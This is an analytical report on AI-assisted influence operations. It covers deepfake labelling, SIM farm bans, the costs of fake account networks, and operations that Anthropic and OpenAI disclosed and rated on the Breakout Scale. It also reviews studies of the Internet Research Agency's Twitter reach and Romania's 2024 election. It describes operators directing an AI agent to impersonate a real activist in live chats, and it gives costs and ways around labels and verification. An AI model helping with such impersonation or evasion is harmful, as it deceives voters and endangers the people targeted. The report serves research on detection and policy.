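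People running a covert operation have no reason to put a visible label on their deepfakes. A platform can add its own label if it recognises the fake, but in experiments warnings reduced the influence of deepfakes and did not eliminate it. Viewers might also take a missing label as a sign that a video is real.

Machine-readable marks are more promising because the company that runs the generator adds them, whatever its customer intends. A platform that finds one doesn't have to rely on the weak detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested. But a mark may not survive until someone checks it, and an operator running an open model controls whether the software adds one, so a missing mark doesn't show that a video is real. The model that fooled the volunteers completely was an open one.

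Article 50 also covers how chatbots and AI agents identify themselves, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). In principle, this duty applies to personas run by AI, but an operator who hides behind invented people is unlikely to disclose that those personas are bots. The duty does not apply to personas run by hired staff.

A country-of-origin label would have exposed the Internet Research Agency's supposed Americans, who worked in St Petersburg, but it does nothing about a domestic operator who invents local voters. The University of Cambridge team recommends such labels but warns that people can get around them and that many vendors of fake accounts sell ways to do so. Fake accounts on Telegram and WhatsApp, where phone numbers are visible, rise slightly in price before elections. This suggests that labels would mostly lead operators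 to buy local accounts at little extra cost.

The British ban on SIM farms targets the supply of accounts instead. Many platforms reject cheap virtual phone numbers, so vendors need large banks of physical SIM cards, which police can find and seize. The ban makes it illegal to possess or supply this equipment without a legitimate reason. Courts in England and Wales can impose a fine of any size, while in Scotland and Northern Ireland the fine is £5,000. The ban took effect six months after the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April.

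*VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that tips from the mobile operator VodafoneThree led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. Nick Sharp of the National Crime Agency said SIM farms let criminals "create huge numbers of fake online accounts". But the arrests concerned fraud, and it is too early to know whether the ban has made political personas scarcer.

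If British verifications became as expensive as Japanese ones, the 1,500 accounts in the earlier budget would cost about $7,400 instead of $150, making the cheap version of the network five times as expensive. But an operator can avoid the increase by using phone numbers from another country, except where users can see the country code. After Russia banned third-party account registrations, vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025, but vendors based in Russia kept selling verifications for other countries, according to the Cambridge team.

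The country-of-origin labels and the ban would work better together, because the labels make a persona's supposed location matter and the ban makes a British location harder to buy. Neither would affect a deepfake that a real person posts from a real account.

### Whether videos die and networks survive

People often argue that personas are more worrying because a debunked video quickly loses its effect, while a persona network persists or its operator rebuilds it. The fake Pentagon photograph supports the claim about debunked fakes. Many people, including stock traders, had a reason to check it, and the market recovered soon after the debunking.

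Some fakes attract less scrutiny, and an invented recording of a town councillor may never reach a fact-checker. Even after a fake is publicly exposed, the correction may not reach everyone who saw it. CSIS notes that many viewers still don't realise that a famous 2023 image of Pope Francis in a designer coat was AI-generated, although its creator never had to hide from investigators. In the experiments with warnings, some people who accepted that a video was fake still held it against the person shown.

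The evidence that networks last is also mixed. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, but the network itself may have been newer, since operators can acquire old accounts and the websites these accounts promoted were new. In the NATO researchers' test in Riga, platforms removed half the fake accounts within five weeks. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 personas would have to replace about 130 a week, which costs roughly $13 at ten cents per verification.

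New accounts are cheap enough to keep a crowd of anonymous commenters going indefinitely, but they would not restore a trusted persona's contacts and history. Networks that rely on having many accounts are therefore much easier to rebuild than those that rely on relationships.

A network can also publish many pieces of content, while a video is only one, so it is fairer to compare their operators. Someone whose video has failed can make another for a few hundred dollars. The main difference is probably how long each tactic stays hidden. People have a reason to check a video of a faked public event, but not an ordinary opinion from an invented person. The network may have served its purpose before anyone investigates. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) observes that researchers often analyse campaigns only in retrospect.

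## What AI companies and platforms have disclosed

In 2024, OpenAI began publishing cases of influence operations that used its models, and Anthropic followed in 2025. Both companies usually rate the operations on the Breakout Scale, where Category Six is the highest.

The early operations mostly failed. None of the five in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above Category Two on Ben Nimmo's scale for rating influence operations (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024). Nimmo, who had since joined OpenAI, said that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

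The table below covers the nine operations Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, then six that OpenAI disclosed between October 2025 and October 2026. The ratings are the companies' own. A realistic fake here means audio, images or video of a real person or a supposed event, not forged letters or written impersonation. "None reported" means only that the company described none.

| Operation | Invented people | Realistic fakes | Established news outlets | Category |
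|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | None reported | None reported | Local FM radio and news sites | 4 |
| French agency's 70 news sites | Yes | None reported | None reported | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Yes | None reported | None reported | 2 |
| Russian state-media staff | None reported | None reported | Sputnik, RT, RIA Novosti | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Yes | None reported | None reported | 3 |
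| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | None reported | Possibly (images) | None reported | 3 |
| MEK-aligned network, Iran | Yes | Possibly (video) | Only its own broadcasters | 2 |
| Kenyan political tweets | Yes | None reported | None reported | 1 |
| UAE-directed operation | Yes | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| "Stop News", Russia | Yes | Possibly (video) | None reported | 2 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Yes | None reported | None reported | Not rated |
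| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Yes | None reported | None reported | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Yes | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | Yes | Possibly (audio) | Press in Peru and Poland | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | Yes | None reported | About a dozen outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Twelve of the fifteen operations used invented people. Four may have used realistic fakes, but the companies did not clearly describe a deepfake of a well-known person in any of them. In Bangladesh, for example, one person used Claude to write at least 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic could see the prompts but not the finished images.

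Ten of the 13 rated operations were Category Three or below. The other three had all got material into news outlets.

### The network of 70 news sites

The French advertising agency had plenty of content but hardly any readers. It registered its web domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and created most of its 250 commenting accounts in June and July. It asked Claude to write every article in the same format, with strict length limits and three or four links to other pages on the same site, to raise the sites' search rankings.

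Some of the articles were original, and others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant. The agency sometimes wrote opposite slants on the same story for different audiences. It also added politics to stories that had none and moved stories to sites in unrelated countries without their original context.

The sites backed different political sides, which fits a firm working for whoever pays. They focused on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in the Congo-Rwanda conflict, but it could not confirm who paid and found no sign that a government directed the work. Only 318 of the 8,913 articles were about Congo, and they usually took its government's side. The Congo page was the network's most popular for a time, though most of the fake personas following the network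 in its first weeks were also tied to Congo.

On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Coordination detectors check for this kind of coincidence. The sites also shared hosting, which let Anthropic trace them all to one Claude account.

Writing was probably a tiny part of the agency's costs. If each article ran to 1,000 tokens, generating all 8,913 would cost about $22 at the price Google charges for its cheaper model, not counting the source material. The agency probably paid more, but the expense is very unlikely to have held it back. Anthropic banned the account early, and the sites might have found more readers later if their search rankings had improved.

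### The MEK-aligned network

Anthropic linked an influence operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. At least four participants worked for media run by the MEK's political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. References to a committee that approved content suggest central direction, but Anthropic could not verify how much control the leadership had.

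The operators had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also used impersonation accounts to send an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

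The operators also gathered intelligence from the conversations, using about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside the country by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history.

To reach a wider audience, the operators made video avatars that looked like average Iranians and spoke Persian, and hid that they were AI-generated. The avatars promoted a ten-point plan by Maryam Rajavi, the council's president. The operators also ran a set of Instagram accounts whose first posts didn't name the movement, so that its propaganda would look like neutral news. They spread a fabricated video attacking a member of the Pahlavi family, Iran's former royal house, whose supporters are the MEK's rivals.

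This operation is hard to classify as either fake personas or deepfakes. The operators needed only text to imitate a real activist, the kind of impersonation people usually fear from deepfakes. They also used realistic synthetic video to help create fake personas. These avatars showed people who don't exist, so nobody could expose them by finding the original footage.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its material circulated mainly through the movement's own broadcasters and amplifying accounts. That rating is of little use for judging the chats. The activist's contacts already knew him, so the operators didn't have to spend months building a persona's reputation. A leaked file on Iranians' political views and arrests could also endanger them, even if few people had seen the videos.

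### Getting into the news

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes a case called "Bogus Bylines" that allows a rough comparison of two tactics, because the same Iranian operators tried both. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, which they pitched to editors under seven invented names. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

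*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments attracted few views, likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

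The French agency also used invented journalists, but they wrote for its own new websites. The Iranian operators published roughly one article for every 90 of the agency's, yet reached two categories higher. Their advantage was an audience that somebody else had already built, although we don't know how many of those Facebook followers read the articles.

Some of the outlets were also easy to publish in. One, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), was the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without review. Another, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write authentic-sounding prose, which would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation a few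 years ago.

OpenAI rated the operation it calls "Dark Clark" Category Five, the highest rating it has given. The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. In ChatGPT-written reports to their superiors, they claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to impersonate a regional education authority in Lima. They said they had told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

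A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did hold such an event. The story then appeared in Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

If the operators' account is accurate, they impersonated a real institution in writing and got real people to create the event, without needing a deepfake or a persona network. The deception was about who had arranged the event. A journalist checking whether it had happened, which is the usual way to expose a deepfake, would have found that it had.

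Dark Clark also ran a think tank called the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The center recruited people in Latin America who seem to have done genuine research without knowing they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings and create supposedly leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, so fabricated material did contribute to the operation.

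In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. An investigation by All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station. The operator also arranged for the national broadcaster to carry some of the material in exchange for places on a Russian media training programme. Local news outlets and Telegram channels also spread the material. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

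Anthropic linked the radio operation to Politology, an influence group that grew out of Wagner, and OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to the same group. Both teams may therefore have drawn on years of experience in Prigozhin's organisations, so these results shouldn't be credited to the outlets alone. An amateur with the same access to editors might not have done as well.

An established account can also provide an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian network, Rybar, that used ChatGPT to write batches of posts for various accounts on X and Telegram. Some posts in a batch received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the account's popularity probably mattered more than whether AI had written the post. This is better evidence about distribution than comparing unrelated operations, because the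 same operators produced each batch.

### Institutions made from borrowed names

Several operators tried to establish their own authority rather than rely on a newspaper's. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

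OpenAI checked 36 of the articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The institute presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as a migration expert, using her real name and photograph. Checking that she existed would therefore have made the site look more credible, and a reader would have had to look up her field to spot the deception.

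The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. These posts received few views, though related Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It also found that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not establish how they were connected to the Russian operators.

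The UAE-directed operation targeted a much smaller audience. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a human rights group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. The operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence but could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

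Chinese operators also tried to influence people through someone with an existing following. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign it calls "Data Center Bandwagon", in which a team posed as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers and other residents of the United States. The team used these personas to encourage a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to criticise American policies. It also posted about rising electricity bills, with links to legitimate news stories. OpenAI did not give the campaign a Breakout rating, but found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the team's own accounts.

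### How much the ratings can tell us

Bot Mutiny reports that, across 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Similarly, the widest authentic reach in Anthropic's nine cases came through state media, including radio and global television.

This result follows partly from how the Breakout Scale is defined. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media repeat its material, so any operation that gets into the news outranks one that doesn't. We would need to count viewers to test whether outlets provide larger audiences.

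The few figures available are less clear-cut. Anthropic matched text from a Russian state-media worker to a Telegram post with about 2,090 views, though the text also appeared elsewhere, including in a similar story by RIA Novosti. The Category Two operation "Stop News", run from Russia, drew far more views with an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia's role in Africa. One of its videos had 63,300 views, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), and 50 videos on YouTube had about 255,000 views in total. We can't tell how many of these views came from real people.

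Even so, the newsreader may not have been a cheap way to reach people. The YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views. If each video had cost $264, as in the cheaper video budget, each view would have cost about 5 cents, dozens of times the price of showing an advert in the Riga test. The operators probably spent less on most videos, because they mixed short clips of the newsreader with other footage. For the most elaborate videos, they asked ChatGPT to write a separate visual prompt for every two sentences of the script, then apparently used another company's model to generate the scenes.

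The boundary between Categories Two and Three is particularly unreliable. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category Two because its material appeared on several platforms without spreading into authentic communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that its videos had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms.

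OpenAI also corrected its rating of Stop News, which it first placed in Category Three because British websites appeared to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the site owners' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

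Because of these problems, the table is more useful for distinguishing operations that reached the news from those that stayed on social media than for ranking the ten operations in the lowest three categories.

### What the companies miss

Realistic fakes may be more common than the table suggests. Claude did not generate images or video when Anthropic investigated these operations, so an operator who wanted a deepfake had to make it elsewhere. OpenAI could see the scripts for the Stop News videos but could not confirm which service had produced the videos. Language-model companies are well placed to find people writing posts for fake personas, but they may miss someone who makes a fake video with another company's software and never uses a language model.

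Operators also change their methods after exposure. VIGINUM found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports about it. OpenAI then saw the operators focus on text and short videos. A count from one year may therefore reflect what investigators had learned to recognise the year before.

Some operators run campaigns without the AI models that companies monitor. A person connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. OpenAI concluded that the wider programme involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used locally installed AI models.

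The companies' interventions can also lower the ratings. An operation that loses access to its model before it has built an audience will get a low rating, even if it might have done well with more time. Anthropic says it disrupted several of the operations it reported at this stage. The low ratings are therefore weaker evidence that persona networks fail than they would be if the companies had left the operations running.

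Operators' own records can make an operation look more successful than it was. The Malaysian platform's dashboard counted millions of views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify the count, and some of the views may have been artificial. The Dark Clark team took credit for events it had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept its reports at face value. We have outside evidence of the school event and the Polish politician's response, but the evidence that the operators caused them comes partly from the operators themselves.

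Anthropic and OpenAI also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so twelve out of fifteen is not an estimate of how many operations worldwide use invented people. OpenAI also has a direct interest in some of the subjects it reports on. One of the Chinese campaigns attacked the construction of AI data centres, and accounts linked to the other spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. This interest may affect which campaigns OpenAI highlights, but it doesn't cast doubt on the evidence about the accounts.

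Social media platforms can see much of what AI companies miss, including who viewed a post. But platforms that look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour will also tend to find persona networks rather than deepfakes that one real person uploads from their own account. Outside researchers also have less access to platform data than they once had. Musser used files Twitter had released about the operations it removed, but the company stopped publishing them after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

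Successful operations may be the hardest to find. OpenAI learned about Dark Clark largely because the operation's staff used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. Linvill told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. A team that planted the same story but wrote its own reports might never have appeared in the table.

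## Measured effects of fake account networks

AI companies can see what an operator writes, but not whether it changes a reader's mind. To measure that, researchers need to know which real people a network's posts reached and what those people thought before and afterwards. Two teams measured this for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts. Both had surveys of Twitter users from the years when the agency was active, and Twitter later disclosed which accounts the agency had run.

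### The data Twitter released

Twitter and the US Senate Intelligence Committee identified the agency's accounts in early 2018. Twitter then released data on them and on accounts it linked to other governments. Researchers have also used this data to study the accounts themselves. *Troll and divide*, for example, looked at whether state-run trolls used more polarised language than ordinary users.

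Twitter never explained in detail how it identified the accounts in the files, and any it missed would look like ordinary users. The public version of the files also left out the numeric identifiers of most accounts, so researchers had to ask Twitter for a restricted version to match accounts with survey respondents.

The company no longer publishes such files, so researchers have no comparable list of the networks it has removed since and can't easily repeat the two studies on newer operations.

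### What appeared in Americans' feeds

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names with the polling firm YouGov. The firm surveyed them three times between April and late October 2016, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers identified the accounts each person followed and collected the roughly 1.2 billion posts and retweets those accounts made in the eight months before the election. They then picked out those from accounts that Twitter had listed as part of foreign influence campaigns.

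At least one post from the agency appeared in the feeds of 63% of respondents, which would correspond to 32 million of the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter. Most of these posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary users.

The agency's posts were a small part of what people saw. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 of them a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average is misleading because the median respondent received none. About 15 people, or 1% of respondents, accounted for 70% of exposures to agency posts, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

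### Attitudes and votes in 2016

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April and late October. The questions covered eight issues, including a border wall and tariffs on China, and how far apart people thought the two candidates were. People who had received more of the agency's posts did not change their views in any consistent direction. The typical estimate was about 0.05 standard deviations for the issues and 0.06 for the perceived gap between the candidates.

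The results for voting were similar. The researchers estimated that the posts reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase.

The agency's tweets are very unlikely to have decided the election by persuading the people who saw them. The interval describes Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them, the top of the interval, had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin among Twitter users would have moved by 1.56 points. Assuming that Twitter users were as likely to vote as everyone else, the margin in the whole electorate would have moved by about 0.33 points, less than half of the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states that decided the election.

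Nobody assigned the posts at random, so these estimates do not prove cause and effect. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes differences that stay fixed, such as upbringing, but not changes that were already under way. For example, someone already warming to Trump might have followed more pro-Trump accounts and so received more of the agency's posts. That would make the posts look more persuasive than they were, which strengthens the researchers' finding of no shift towards Trump.

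### People who interacted with the agency's accounts

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied people who had closer contact with the accounts. They used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They counted both direct interactions, such as liking or retweeting one of the agency's posts, and indirect ones, such as following someone who mentioned one of its accounts.

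About 19% of respondents had interacted with the agency's accounts at some point. To measure a change, though, the researchers needed people whose first interaction fell between the two surveys, and there were only 44 of them. They compared these 44 with 1,106 people who had no recorded interaction. They used six measures:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
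- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

None of the six measures changed detectably. However, a comparison with a group of only 44 can reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 SD or larger. It could therefore have missed an effect as large as that of the deepfake of a Dutch politician, which lowered his ratings by about 0.3 SD.

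The researchers also ran a larger test using surveys from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. They again found no effect, even among the 67 who had interacted with them three or more times. This test covered the 2016 election, but it measured only how liberal or conservative people said they were, and people may be slow to change that label.

Like Eady and colleagues, Bail and colleagues think the fake accounts mostly reached people who had already made up their minds. The best predictor of interacting with the fake accounts was following political accounts almost entirely from one's own side. Even among people who did interact with the agency's accounts, those interactions made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

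*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes contrary evidence from a working paper on users whom the agency's automated accounts had contacted directly. Those users later changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets, but the working paper presents this as a correlation.

### What these studies can rule out

A study may find no statistically significant effect because it was too small, so Eady and colleagues also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of their 18 attitude measures, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. An effect just below that limit would still move about 8 people in 100 from one side of an evenly divided question to the other. Their estimates were much smaller, but the test does not rule out effects large enough to matter to a campaign.

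Both studies covered only Twitter. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored material over two years, and the agency was active on Instagram too. Eady and colleagues also looked only at posts, so their results don't cover images and videos that people shared in other ways.

Neither study could detect effects that reached everyone. When the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two of the agency's tweets in an article, its readers saw them whether or not the tweets had appeared in their feeds. If the article changed opinions, it would have done so in both groups being compared, without changing the difference between them. The same problem arises if fake accounts influence what a politician talks about or what a platform recommends to all its users.

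Public alarm about an operation can have its own effects. Eady and colleagues suggest that the agency's greatest success may have been convincing Americans that its campaign had worked, which weakened trust in their elections.

### The Romanian election of 2024

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the case people most often cite as evidence that fake accounts can swing a vote. In early November, polls put Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, below 1%. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.94%. Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024) reports that President Klaus Iohannis then declassified intelligence documents about a TikTok campaign supporting Georgescu. On 6 December, two days after that report, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

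The table draws mainly on one of those documents, the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), and on Šlerka's later investigation, *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (2025).

| Who promoted Georgescu | What they did | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 27,217 fake accounts | Mostly posted comments supporting him and the nationalist party AUR | TikTok found and removed them in December 2024 |
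| A network of 25,000 accounts | Became very active two weeks before the vote | The intelligence service reported it, but TikTok disputes it |
| More than 20,000 accounts created in 2022 and 2023 | Posted over 2.1 million comments | Prosecutors allege it |
| Volunteers | Posted videos, hashtags and comments, following instructions on Telegram | TikTok and journalists confirmed it |
| TikTok users who received money | Promoted him, often in livestreams | TikTok confirmed that one businessman sent them $381,000 in a month |
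| About 130 influencers hired for a rival party's campaign | Used hashtags that someone had changed to ones associated with Georgescu | The hashtags did change, but who changed them is disputed |

Fake accounts promoted Georgescu, but investigators disagree about how many belonged to his campaign. TikTok told Romanian and EU authorities that it had seen no evidence of a coordinated network as large as the intelligence service described. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* reports this from documents that a US congressional committee obtained. TikTok's statement may be consistent with its removal of 27,217 accounts, because a commercial seller of fake engagement ran those accounts and also used them to promote a party.

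The intelligence note provides little evidence that one operator ran the 25,000 accounts it describes. It says each account had its own IP address and treats this as a sign of a sophisticated operation, but 25,000 real supporters would also have had many different IP addresses. More specific figures that TikTok gave the authorities suggest that much of the activity was genuine. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in every video. It judged that 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu and attributed the rest to real people who supported him voluntarily.

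The paid promotion is better documented. In 2025, prosecutors charged the businessman with 265 counts of bribing voters, involving about $879,000 in TikTok gifts. A separate agency offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. Registering 27,217 TikTok accounts would cost about $3,000 at an average of 11 cents per verification. Even if the seller charged several times that, the fake accounts were probably among the cheapest parts of the campaign.

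Russia's role is less clear. The declassified documents strongly suggested, but did not directly state, that Russia had tried to influence the election, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. A French government study found that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers (Ernst, *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*). On 3 December 2026, Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in 2025, said he could confirm that Georgescu had ties to Russia. He gave no details but promised a report, according to 24 Канал's *Російський слід у виборах Румунії* (2026).

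### Whether the campaign changed votes in Romania

The court annulled the election because of unequal treatment of the candidates and breaches of the rules on campaigning and funding. It did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Dan said in November 2026 that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the decision (Nitu, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, 2026).

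Georgescu gained more than 20 points in under four weeks, far more than researchers usually find for any kind of political advertising. His TikTok videos gained 52 million views in the week beginning 18 November. In a survey of Romanians aged 18 to 35, 73% said they had seen content about him often or very often, whether or not they followed his account.

This makes it plausible that TikTok helped him become known, but the timing alone can't show how much of his support came from it. The polls may have missed some of his supporters from the start. Many young Romanians were also ready to vote for an outsider, since up to 90% of them considered politicians dishonest in a 2024 poll. Some of the most striking figures include the days after the vote, when the news covered him widely. His following grew from about 20,000 to over 540,000 by the end of November, and the main Telegram channel for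 volunteers grew from 1,088 subscribers on election day to 5,005 a week later.

Even if TikTok won him the first round, we would still have to separate the effect of the fake accounts from that of the volunteers, the paid influencers and his own videos. The accounts TikTok removed had 70,800 followers in total, or fewer than three each, so they could hardly have reached many voters by posting to their own followers. Their comments and likes might instead have led TikTok's algorithm to recommend his videos to more people. Šlerka notes that neither the court nor the intelligence service examined how the operation affected the algorithm.

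Eady and colleagues' method would not settle this, because it reconstructs a Twitter feed from the accounts a person followed, and TikTok shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow. According to the Romanian intelligence note, think tanks have also complained that TikTok's official data service supplies less than researchers could collect from its public pages. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, and *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) uses the Romanian election as a case study of the resulting disputes. The European Commission was still investigating TikTok's handling of the election in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

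Few studies seem to measure how newer fake networks affect real audiences. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) investigates how TikTok shapes Americans' views of China, but it covers influencers with their own audiences, so it provides little evidence about invented people. Monitoring groups mostly count accounts. For instance, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties before Romania's repeat election in May 2025, but that count doesn't show whether they persuaded anyone.

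### Whether cheaper networks would also fail

The studies of the Internet Research Agency don't show that its network had no effect, so they don't support the conclusion that cheaper networks will have none. Even a very small effect can be worth paying for if the network is cheap enough.

The agency spent about $1.25 million a month, or $10 million over the eight months that Eady and colleagues studied. At the top of their interval, 0.78% of 51 million Twitter users would be about 400,000 votes at $25 each, a quarter of the $100 per persuaded voter that Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated for video adverts. An effect a tenth as large, which a survey of 1,496 people could not detect, would be 40,000 votes at $250 each. A network that cost a tenth as much would bring that back down to $25. The data are also consistent with zero effect, in which case even a cheaper network would have gained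 no votes.

Lower costs also don't solve the agency's main problem, which was getting attention from people who didn't already agree with it. One percent of its accounts produced 89% of the posts that reached respondents' feeds. An operator who spent the savings on more accounts like the other 99% would reach few extra people. This argument is fairly strong for networks that post to their own followers on a platform like the Twitter of 2016. It is weaker for networks that boost a real person's videos on a platform like TikTok, because those accounts don't need followers.

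The effect also depends on the candidate, as it did in the experiments. Nearly every American voter had an opinion of Trump and Clinton by late 2016, but Georgescu was almost unknown a month before Romania's 2024 presidential vote, so making his name familiar could have helped him. The American studies are therefore a poor guide to elections with a little-known candidate.

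## Deepfakes in elections and wars

Eady and colleagues could compare what Americans thought before and after the Internet Research Agency's posts reached their feeds. The field evidence on deepfakes is weaker. Researchers have counted the fakes that appeared around elections and traced how some of them spread, but they rarely know who saw a particular fake, let alone how those people voted.

### Counts from 2024

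Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* had recorded in that year's elections worldwide. They report in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that 39 involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to read out typed messages.

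"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" estimated the cost of getting a similar result without AI in each of the 39 deceptive cases, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a photo editor. The estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. Cheapfakes, which are made without AI, were also much more common. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many of them as AI-made fakes in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. In India, someone made a cheapfake by cutting the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

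This kind of deception was therefore already affordable before AI. AI may still make it more frequent by removing the need to find an actor, wait for the recording and trust the actor to keep quiet.

*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by IPIE, an international panel of researchers, has a longer list, with 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. Candidates and parties produced 25% of them and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. IPIE judged that AI played a harmful role in 69% of the incidents. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's figure, because harm is a broader category than deception.

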